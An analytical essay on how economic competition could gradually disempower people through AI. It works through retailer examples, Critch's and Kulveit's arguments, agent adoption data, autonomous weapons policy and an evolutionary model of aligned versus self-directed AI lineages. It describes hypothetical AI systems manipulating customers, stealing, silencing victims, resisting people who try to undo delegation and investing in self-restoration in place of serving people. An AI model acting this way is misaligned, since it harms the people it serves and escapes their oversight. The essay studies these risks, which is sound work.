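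Some of the AIs in this scenario don't do as they are told. Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to make AI try to do what people want, and his automated companies end up manipulating customers and stealing. An AI that silences victims has disobeyed if it was told to reduce crime, but not if it was told to reduce reports of crime. Competition can push people to give the second kind of instruction knowingly. For example, a retailer that aims at fair refunds may lose business to one that aims at five-star ratings.

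### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, looks for the fault in the economy as a whole. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that carry on even if particular participants drop out or swap roles. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also doesn't matter much who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explains that market roles such as producer and consumer account for the result better than particular firms' choices do.

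Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers. Managers find it can direct their staff by itself, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction and robots, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

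In one variation on Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps replacing slow producers with faster ones, whoever they are. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI or company won't be enough, since another will take over its role. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another.

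The middle of the story is more convincing than its ending. Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that conflict with human survival, so these AIs have misaligned goals. A company could automate just as fully and trade just as fast with an AI that pays all its profits to the shareholders and stops when they ask. Competition rewards the company for producing cheaply, which doesn't require withholding the proceeds from its owners. Something else has to explain why the owners of such companies would let the farmland run out.

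### Ten retailers with obedient AI

The owners might not be able to afford to stop. Suppose ten rival retailers each earn $10 million a year, and each can hand its pricing, buying and staffing decisions to an AI. The AI obeys its owner, answers every question truthfully and gives up control whenever the owner asks. It costs $2 million a year and replaces 100 office staff who cost $5 million, so it saves $3 million. But a retailer with lower costs also cuts its prices to win customers. Suppose the price cuts after each handover reduce each retailer's yearly profit by $0.3 million, including that of the retailer that made the handover.

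| Retailers using the AI | Profit of each retailer using it | Profit of each retailer not using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10.0 million |
| 1 | $12.7 million | $9.7 million |
| 5 | $11.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 9 | $10.3 million | $7.3 million |
| 10 | $10.0 million | – |

Each owner earns $2.7 million more by handing over to AI than by not doing so, whatever the others do. All ten therefore hand over, and they end up earning the same as they did at the start. Customers save $30 million through lower prices, the companies that supply the AI take in $20 million, and 1,000 people lose $50 million in wages.

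Now one owner considers taking the decisions back from the AI. The AI is ready to return them at once, but it truthfully forecasts that this would cut profit to $7.3 million. If the owner needs $8 million a year to repay a bank, the retailer can't survive the change, even though the owner has full legal control of the AI.

The staff have lost influence too. An owner who wanted to reject valid refund claims once needed the cooperation of staff who could argue, resign or call a newspaper. Now the owner only needs an AI that does as it is told, so the AI's obedience has removed a check on the owner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. By that standard, human influence over the ten retailers has fallen, although no AI has disobeyed an instruction.

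This doesn't yet make people worse off overall. Customers are $30 million better off, and the 1,000 staff may find other work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that people can depend on AI without ending up disempowered. Disempowerment requires that they permanently lose any realistic way to restore their influence. The danger is greater if the same thing happens in every industry and there is no other work to find.

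### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that consents to their rule. People also control institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy. But much of what keeps institutions serving people is a side effect of this dependence, which shrinks as AI takes over human work.

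Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the workforce threatens $40 of that, so the government has to listen. If AI does most of the work and people's work brings in only $10 of every $100, the same strike threatens $5. Even if the strikers have the same rights and grievances as before, they have much less to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services. Most Saudis do lack a say in how their country is run, however. Oil states are therefore better evidence that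 people can lose influence, or never gain it, than that they will end up in poverty.

Culture may change as well. Until now, beliefs that killed a society's members or made them unproductive also weakened the society. Once AI does the work, a country could adopt ideas terrible for its people without falling behind its rivals. Tom Davidson, otherwise a critic of the argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

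Changes in the economy, culture and the state can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that have automated can lobby for laws that favour automation, while films and articles made by AI make automation seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes can happen even if every AI follows the goals it was given. An AI that raises a retailer's profits or speeds up a ministry's paperwork has no instruction to keep people influential in society.

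### Cheap labour or autonomous AI

Of the main arguments that competition leads to misalignment, this one depends least on how engineers train AI, because it concerns the cost and quality of the AI's work, not what the AI wants. A hand-built pipeline that replaced the 100 office staff would affect their wages and bargaining power just as a model trained by reinforcement learning would. The argument does require some method of making AI good enough to replace most people. Christiano makes a similar point about a different danger, AI that seeks influence for itself, which he says could arise whether the trial and error happens inside a training run or through engineers adjusting an automated company.

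Kulveit and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't require agentic AI. Suppose two of a retailer's 100 employees can use tool AI to do the work of all 100 while personally approving every decision. If sales don't grow, the other 98 still lose their jobs. A law requiring human approval would preserve people's bargaining power only if approving the work took nearly as many people as doing it. Much of this argument therefore holds even if the prevalence claim is false and most AI remains a tool.

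Critch makes a related point with a story about two countries that each build a system to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts the same catastrophic war in both versions. Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person is both able and free to doubt the system.

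Autonomy matters more for whether people can reverse course. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Obedient AIs wouldn't resist, but people would still depend on them to do the work. AI advisers create some of this dependence too, but a firm that has kept human decision-makers will find it easier to go back.

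### Owners and voters

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own the companies. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition from newly made AIs may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners can also have AIs invest for them, so they needn't be skilled investors to keep up. Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, but not to disempower everyone.

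In a comment under Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit replies that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more just as it came to need them less. Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on the state. Kulveit still seems right, because a worker who loses her savings can earn a living, while someone who lives on dividends or benefits cannot, so the same failure by the state would do much more damage. But if he is right, most people would be at the mercy of whoever controls the state, which is close to what Davidson predicted.

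People would also keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that humans will retain the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. However, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that votes and formal authority will survive while actual power moves elsewhere. It expects institutions that treat human judgment as a delay to avoid to delegate more, leaving people with less practice at governing and eventually unable to challenge the results.

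Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

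Jedlička (2026) raises a broader form of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. He thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, perhaps well before AI does it. Leaving out these reactions is a serious gap in any prediction of a smooth decline. But resistance works best while institutions still need people. A strike in the early years could threaten $40 of every $100 of government revenue, while a strike after most of the automation would threaten $5.

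### Help from aligned AI

Obedient AI might also help people act together. Davidson doubts that competition could disempower the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies against their will, because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them where they were heading and help them negotiate. He guesses, without data, that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also without data, instead calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, even when AI is aligned to its user and developer.

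The ten retailers show why good advice might not be enough. If they all gave up the AI, each would still earn $10 million, so a binding agreement to do so would cost them nothing. But it would raise customers' bills by $30 million, and competition law may forbid it. The government could ban the AI instead, but it might not if it feared losing business to countries without a ban. An AI that explained this truthfully would help everyone understand the problem, but they would still disagree about who should pay to solve it.

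Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. States may be unable to check one another's AI, because an inspector would need access to code and training data, and a state that distrusts the inspector won't grant it. Companies may find that customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, but still thinks it unlikely, since companies need truthful AI for their own work and could use it internally.

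Much of the disagreement is about whom an aligned AI obeys. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials increasingly signing what it gives them. He argues that an AI serving the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would fight this. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see their own loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. That objection seems strong for a company with a single owner. It is weaker for a government, where no one official may have the authority to change those goals and each may hesitate to give it to another.

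Davidson would leave much of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual change gives people time to study the problem with help from more capable AI. *Token Taxes* instead recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Waiting would make a good tax easier to design, but voters may find it harder to get one passed once the government no longer depends on their work.

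## Does the pressure toward autonomy depend on the training method?

The demand for autonomous AI could be the same under every training method, even though some methods produce it easily and others hardly at all. Buyers may not care how an AI learned to deliver results, as Gwern argues, but they can want something for decades before anyone can make it. How soon a government or a retailer can do without people's work therefore depends partly on whether engineers can build AI that works well without supervision.

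### Demand and supply

Shahidi and colleagues call the demand for AI agents "derived demand", meaning that people want agents for the results they produce. Someone who has an agent compile a price list for gas grills does so to get a good grill, and that reason has nothing to do with how engineers trained the agent.

The supply of autonomy does depend on the training method. Suppose a retailer saves $4 per complaint by letting an AI system pay refunds without an employee's approval, and each mistake the employee would have caught costs $100. A text-predicting model in a loop makes such a mistake in 5% of cases, which costs an average of $5 per complaint, so the retailer keeps the employee. Reinforcement learning lowers the error rate to 1% and the average cost to $1, so the retailer drops the employee. A hand-written pipeline makes almost no mistakes but can handle only the simplest third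 of complaints, so the retailer automates that third. The saving is $4 per automated complaint in every case, but the training method determines whether the retailer automates none of the work, all of it or a third.

In general, a firm hands over a job when

*S > C(m),*

where *S* is the saving from autonomy and *C(m)* is the extra cost, including mistakes, under method *m*. For the prevalence claim to be independent of the training method, some available method must always satisfy this condition.

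The two sides aren't fully separate, because what people ask of an agent depends on what it can understand. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where wishes are easy to state. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about light, parks and the age of the building without having said so. If one training method were much better at learning such wishes, agents trained with it could serve markets that other agents couldn't.

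Several findings would suggest that the pressure toward autonomy depends on the training method. One would be that a method produced excellent advisers for many years, but well-funded attempts to turn them into agents kept failing and no other method produced agents either. Another would be that autonomy spread whenever a certain technique got cheaper, and spread just as fast in industries with little competition as in fiercely competitive ones. Language models come close to testing the first possibility because they started out as almost pure tools.

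### From text prediction to agents

People were trying to build office agents before language models worked well. In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training programs by reinforcement learning to use a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse. Reinforcement learning had just produced AlphaGo, but it did not produce a usable office assistant, so any demand for one went unmet at the time.

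OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, only predicted text. When the company began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, customers sent in a passage and got back a continuation. The turn toward agents began in December 2021, when OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and scroll through pages. A month later it presented InstructGPT, trained with reinforcement learning on people's ratings to follow instructions instead of continuing them.

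In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method for making a language model alternate between writing out its reasoning and naming an action. They gave the model one or two worked examples and no further training. Its success rate was higher than that of systems trained for the tasks by imitation or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 10 points on simulated online shopping. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a text predictor can be an agent without being trained as one.

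The early products were much less impressive. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and let it set its own subtasks. It attracted huge interest within days, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps. Better software around the model helped a great deal. In a 2024 test on real bugs in published programs, GPT-4 Turbo fixed about 1.3% when it only received the relevant files. The same model fixed about 12.5% when a program called SWE-agent let it repeatedly open files, edit them and run tests.

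Developers then added more reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI used it again for Deep Research, released in February 2025, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. Google had introduced a product of the same name a few months earlier. Shahidi and colleagues treat OpenAI's version as the typical AI agent and note that competitors quickly copied it.

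This history is strong evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that AI would stay a tool by default. Although the training method produced text predictors, the market did not stay limited to them. Developers tried to turn them into agents almost immediately, while the results were still poor, which suggests that they expected people to want agents.

It is weaker evidence that the training method doesn't matter. Agents became reliable enough to sell widely only after developers had added a lot of reinforcement learning, but the models were also getting larger and the surrounding software was improving. We therefore can't tell how reliable agents would have become with loops alone. SWE-agent suggests there would have been some progress, but it fixed only one fault in eight, which is not enough for most employers.

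The history also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A few companies did most of the work, and they hired from one another and read the same papers. Many of their researchers had wanted to build general agents long before the companies had customers. If OpenAI had been a monopoly, it might still have built agents, though perhaps more slowly.

### Traders, cars and recommendations

Older kinds of automation provide more independent cases. Share trading became largely autonomous through programs that used rules and statistics people had written into them. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, noted that high-frequency traders were typically estimated to account for at least half of share trading. That was before the revival of neural networks that led to today's AI. Trading suited hand-written programs because the data were already numbers and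 success could be measured in dollars.

Demand for self-driving cars was strong too, but supply took much longer. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Engineers trained neural networks on labelled examples to recognise pedestrians, wrote many of the driving rules by hand, and later tried training a single network to turn camera images directly into steering. They kept the goal of removing the driver each time they changed methods. For years no method achieved it with an acceptable accident rate, so most cars with automated steering still needed a driver to take over and to be held responsible for accidents.

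Recommendation systems have changed methods several times. In the late 1990s Amazon compared which products the same customers bought. Netflix later used statistical models of viewers' ratings, and YouTube moved to neural networks and then reinforcement learning. With every method, the software chose what to show without an employee's approval, because nobody could review millions of choices a day. But the method did affect how far ahead the software optimized, as YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning showed.

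The evidence suggests that the pressure to remove human approval is much the same whatever the training method. The method does affect when autonomy arrives and how much planning comes with it. Several methods have worked for narrow jobs with a clear measure of success, so banning one probably wouldn't prevent autonomy for long. This is much less certain for open-ended work, such as running a project or negotiating with a supplier, because the only agents that do it at all well combine text prediction, reinforcement learning and a loop. Their success doesn't show that other methods would have worked.

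### The size of the incentive

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy could gain from agents. It compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers and can multiply. Output in the two worlds is

*Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)*

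*Agent World: Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1−α)*

where *K* is machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people, somewhere between one and ten. Sytsma sets *α* at 0.35, so adding enough agents to double the labour force immediately raises output by about 57%.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit can run. Agents also do research, which raises *A*. Each agent does the research of one to twenty people, while a tool makes a human researcher only 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

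| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size in 2045 relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and is 3.55 times as large in 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pull these averages up. The median gap in growth is 2.6 points a year, which over twenty years makes Agent World's economy about 1.65 times as large. Tool World grows faster in roughly 2% of runs, by about a tenth of a point a year, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

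Much of the gap comes from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. In Tool World, the human population limits growth, and tools raise output only by helping researchers, so software that let a refund clerk handle twice as many complaints would not directly raise output. Agents are always at least as productive as the average person. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents never cheat or cause disasters. Sytsma acknowledges that these assumptions make it unsurprising that agents usually win, and describes the result as an upper bound on the benefits.

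The most important factor in the model is how many agents a unit of computing power can support, which varies a thousandfold between runs. That number depends on the efficiency of software as well as hardware, and so at least partly on how developers train AI. The incentive to use agents is enormous when they are cheap to run, but it can vanish when they are expensive. So the incentive depends on supply even in this model, which is about as favourable to agents as a growth model can be.

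The model also measures the gain to society, which can differ a lot from what a firm earns. The ten retailers, for example, all had good reason to adopt the AI but earned no more than before. In other cases, a firm may capture too little of the benefit to have a reason to adopt AI. Sytsma's figures are more relevant to governments, which care about national output, but the model contains only one economy, so it leaves out rivalry between countries.

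A government might still choose tools. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output would justify forgoing agents until 2045, depending on how much the government dislikes risk. If agents carry even a modest chance of catastrophe, avoiding it would easily be worth that much. But limited use of agents might be disappointing, since economies in the model gain little from agents until agents make up most of their researchers.

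### Uptake by late 2026

Real agents have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance projects that clients paid for, ranging from architecture and video to data analysis (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six, in October 2025 and on about 16% in July 2026. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

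Training explains only part of this rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the July results, notes that the newer models also had stronger software around them. All the leading models are trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, so their scores are weak evidence of what other methods could do.

The index measures what agents can do, not how far people let them work alone. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, a client who passed on its work unchecked would usually be passing on bad work, so checking is almost always worthwhile. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. A freelancer, for example, also has to find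 out what the client really wants and deal with changes of mind halfway through.

The capacity to run agents is also growing fast. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could support. It attributes the growth largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. Chip sales are evidence of expected demand, but they don't show how much of this capacity agents use, because the same chips can also run chatbots.

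Ordinary businesses are moving more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Both figures cover AI tools as well as agents, so the share of firms that let AI act without approval must be smaller than a quarter, perhaps much smaller.

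If competition were forcing firms to adopt autonomous AI or go out of business, more of them should have adopted AI by now. Perhaps the pressure is real but takes years to have an effect, since firms must reorganise and their rivals are just as slow. Shahidi and colleagues suggest another reason for slow adoption: buyers want to know when an agent is likely to fail and who will take the blame if it does. The surveys are compatible with the prevalence claim as a forecast for the next decade, but not as a description of the average business in 2026.

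### Armed drones

Weapons are the clearest case of autonomy without modern training. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source without human approval. It needs only a way to recognise the signal, not a language model or reinforcement learning. Since about 1980, ships have carried guns with an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because sailors react too slowly to stop them.

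Jamming has spread autonomy further in Ukraine. Pilots steer small attack drones by video, and the link often fails in the last seconds before impact. Both sides have therefore fielded drones that can lock onto a target and finish the approach alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If so, an army would need roughly a fifth as many drones per hit. The autonomy is narrow, though, because the pilot still chooses the target.

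US policy encourages autonomy while requiring some human judgment. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" is also disputed.

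A Senate committee approved a draft law in June 2026 that would make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the office that would test these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could make it harder to check whether they meet the stricter rules.

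The executive branch is pushing in the same direction. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can verify them. Two weeks after the hearing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes.

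*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first level of readiness by October 2027. Creating it requires authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law. The command's stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap drones. The aim is to save money, and cheap drones save the most when each one doesn't need its own pilot.

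Rivals can try to limit this race by agreement. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

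Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that chooses which truck to hit would break the first version but perhaps not the second, if a general had ordered the offensive. Either version would be difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but two physically identical drones may differ only in a line of software that makes one of them wait for approval, and an army can change that line overnight.

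### Where the law kept a person in charge

Civilian law has sometimes stopped firms from removing people from decisions. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or other qualified professional make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI, but it can't refuse treatment by itself. The rule applies to every insurer in the state, so none loses customers to a rival that has stopped using doctors for these decisions.

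However, requiring a signature may not ensure much review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims by comparing diagnoses with a list of approved tests. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, Cigna got most of the savings of an autonomous system while doctors remained formally in charge, and it needed only simple rules.

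The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German company that calculated credit scores for banks. The company argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The rule can therefore cover a tool whose user nearly always follows its advice, whether the tool is a neural network or a simple formula.

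Liability and licensing can also slow autonomy after an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise returned to the roads in other states the next year with people behind the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and kept expanding its driverless service.

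## When does selection reward AI that serves people?

When California suspended Cruise's permits and let Waymo keep its own, it helped decide which driving software would spread. Customers, employers and insurers make similar choices about AI. Whether their choices reward good conduct depends on quantities such as how often people notice bad conduct and how strongly they respond, so verbal arguments alone can't settle the question.

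The economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks's paper in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen could not see why the paper justified so much confidence without a formal model, when such models are common in biology and economics.

Cowen wanted a model to include two facts. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can give AI something like an employment contract, with pay that depends on results. In economic theory, an employer can get ideal work this way from someone who doesn't mind risk, but someone who dislikes risk will shirk a little. If AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them. Several models now include the first fact, and one includes a rough version of the second.

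### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026) give the fullest answer to Cowen so far in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They study competing lineages of AI, where a lineage might be all the copies of one company's refund agent. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. A self-directed copy spends all its earnings on making further copies, while an aligned copy spends a share *c* of its earnings on a service to people and the rest on copies. "Aligned" describes only what a copy does, and no copy needs to want anything.

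In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves *m* copies. But with probability *p*, a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared model, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, copies survive only if people restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help. In normal generations they may also pay a reward *B*, a fraction of normal earnings, with the same accuracy.

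Let *H* be the number of copies that people's help adds after a shock, and let *kH* be the number that a lineage can restore by itself. On average, each copy then leaves:

| | After a shock | After a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | *sH + kH* | *m(1 − c + sB)* |
| Self-directed copy | *(1 − s)H + kH* | *m(1 + (1 − s)B)* |

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that doubles nine times and loses everything in the tenth generation ends with nothing. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which a single disastrous generation can lower sharply. A lineage may do best with a mix of self-directed copies, which grow faster in normal times, and aligned copies, which people are more likely to restore after a disaster.

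Theorem 1 gives the aligned share *f* that grows fastest. If people help both kinds equally (*s* = 0.5), that share is zero. Aligned copies may make people richer and better able to support AI, but every lineage gains from this, including those that contributed nothing. At the other extreme, every copy is aligned if *s* is above 0.5 and

*(2s − 1)B ≥ c.*

The left side is the extra reward an aligned copy can expect, because 2*s* − 1 is the difference between the two kinds' chances of getting help. The right side is what a copy loses by being aligned. This resembles the kinship rule in biology, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness.

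If the reward is too small for that but *s* is still above 0.5, the share is

*f = hedge − leakage − substitution,*

or zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one, where

*hedge = p × [1 + (1 − s)B] ÷ [c − (2s − 1)B]*

*leakage = (1 − p) × (1 − s) ÷ (2s − 1)*

*substitution = (1 − p) × k ÷ (2s − 1).*

The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance. Leakage is help that people give to self-directed copies by mistake, which provides those copies with some of the insurance even though they don't serve people. Substitution is the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes people's help less valuable.

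### A worked case

Suppose a shock comes once in fifty generations (*p* = 0.02), alignment reduces earnings by a tenth (*c* = 0.1), and people restore copies but don't reward them. With perfect accuracy and no self-restoration, the hedge is 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2, so a fifth of copies are aligned. The share is no higher even under these ideal conditions because a lineage gains little from giving up 10% of its earnings in every normal generation to insure against something so rare.

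If accuracy falls to 0.9, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.12, and the aligned share drops to about 0.08. Other changes have these effects:

| Accuracy | Self-restoration, as a share of human capacity | Reward | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
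| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1 |

Without a reward, alignment disappears once accuracy falls below about 0.86, even if the AI can't restore itself. It also disappears once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it, even if people never make a mistake.

A regular reward works much better than rescue after a disaster. With a reward of 12.5% of earnings and accuracy of 0.9, aligned and self-directed copies both grow by a factor of 1.0125*m* in normal generations. Aligned copies do better after shocks, so they win, even when the AI can restore itself. The reward is the closest thing in the model to Cowen's contracts, and it must be larger when people judge less accurately. Keeping normal growth equal takes a reward of 20% of earnings at an accuracy of 0.75, and 100% at 0.55.

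The insurance also depends on copies of the same lineage behaving differently. Lo and Zhao consider lineages in which all copies act alike in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the worked case without a reward, full alignment would need accuracy above 99.4%, even if the AI couldn't restore itself. Copies of one refund agent tend to treat similar complaints similarly, so this version may be more realistic.

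### Does alignment cost anything?

All these results assume that serving people slows a lineage's growth, but in business it often speeds growth. Retailers, for example, pay more for a refund agent that handles complaints well. If the extra payment more than covers the cost of handling them well, *c* is below zero. Aligned copies then grow faster in normal generations and do at least as well after shocks, so full alignment wins no matter how rare shocks are or how well the AI can restore itself. This is Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument in the model's terms.

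But buyers pay extra only for what they value and think they are getting. If honesty costs an agent 10% of its earnings and buyers recognise it 90% of the time, they must offer a 12.5% premium to offset that cost, as in the worked case. They may pay nothing extra for conduct that protects only other people, just as car buyers may pay nothing extra for cleaner exhaust. Lo and Zhao's model therefore describes well what happens to services that benefit people other than the buyer, but it would exaggerate the danger if read as a forecast for all AI.

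### When AI needs people less

A lineage can also spend money on its own backups, spare servers and repair software. In the worked case with accuracy of 0.9, spending 1% of earnings on alignment buys extra restoration equal to 8% of what people can provide. If the same 1% would buy more restoration when spent on backups, selection favors lineages that spend nothing on alignment and protect themselves instead.

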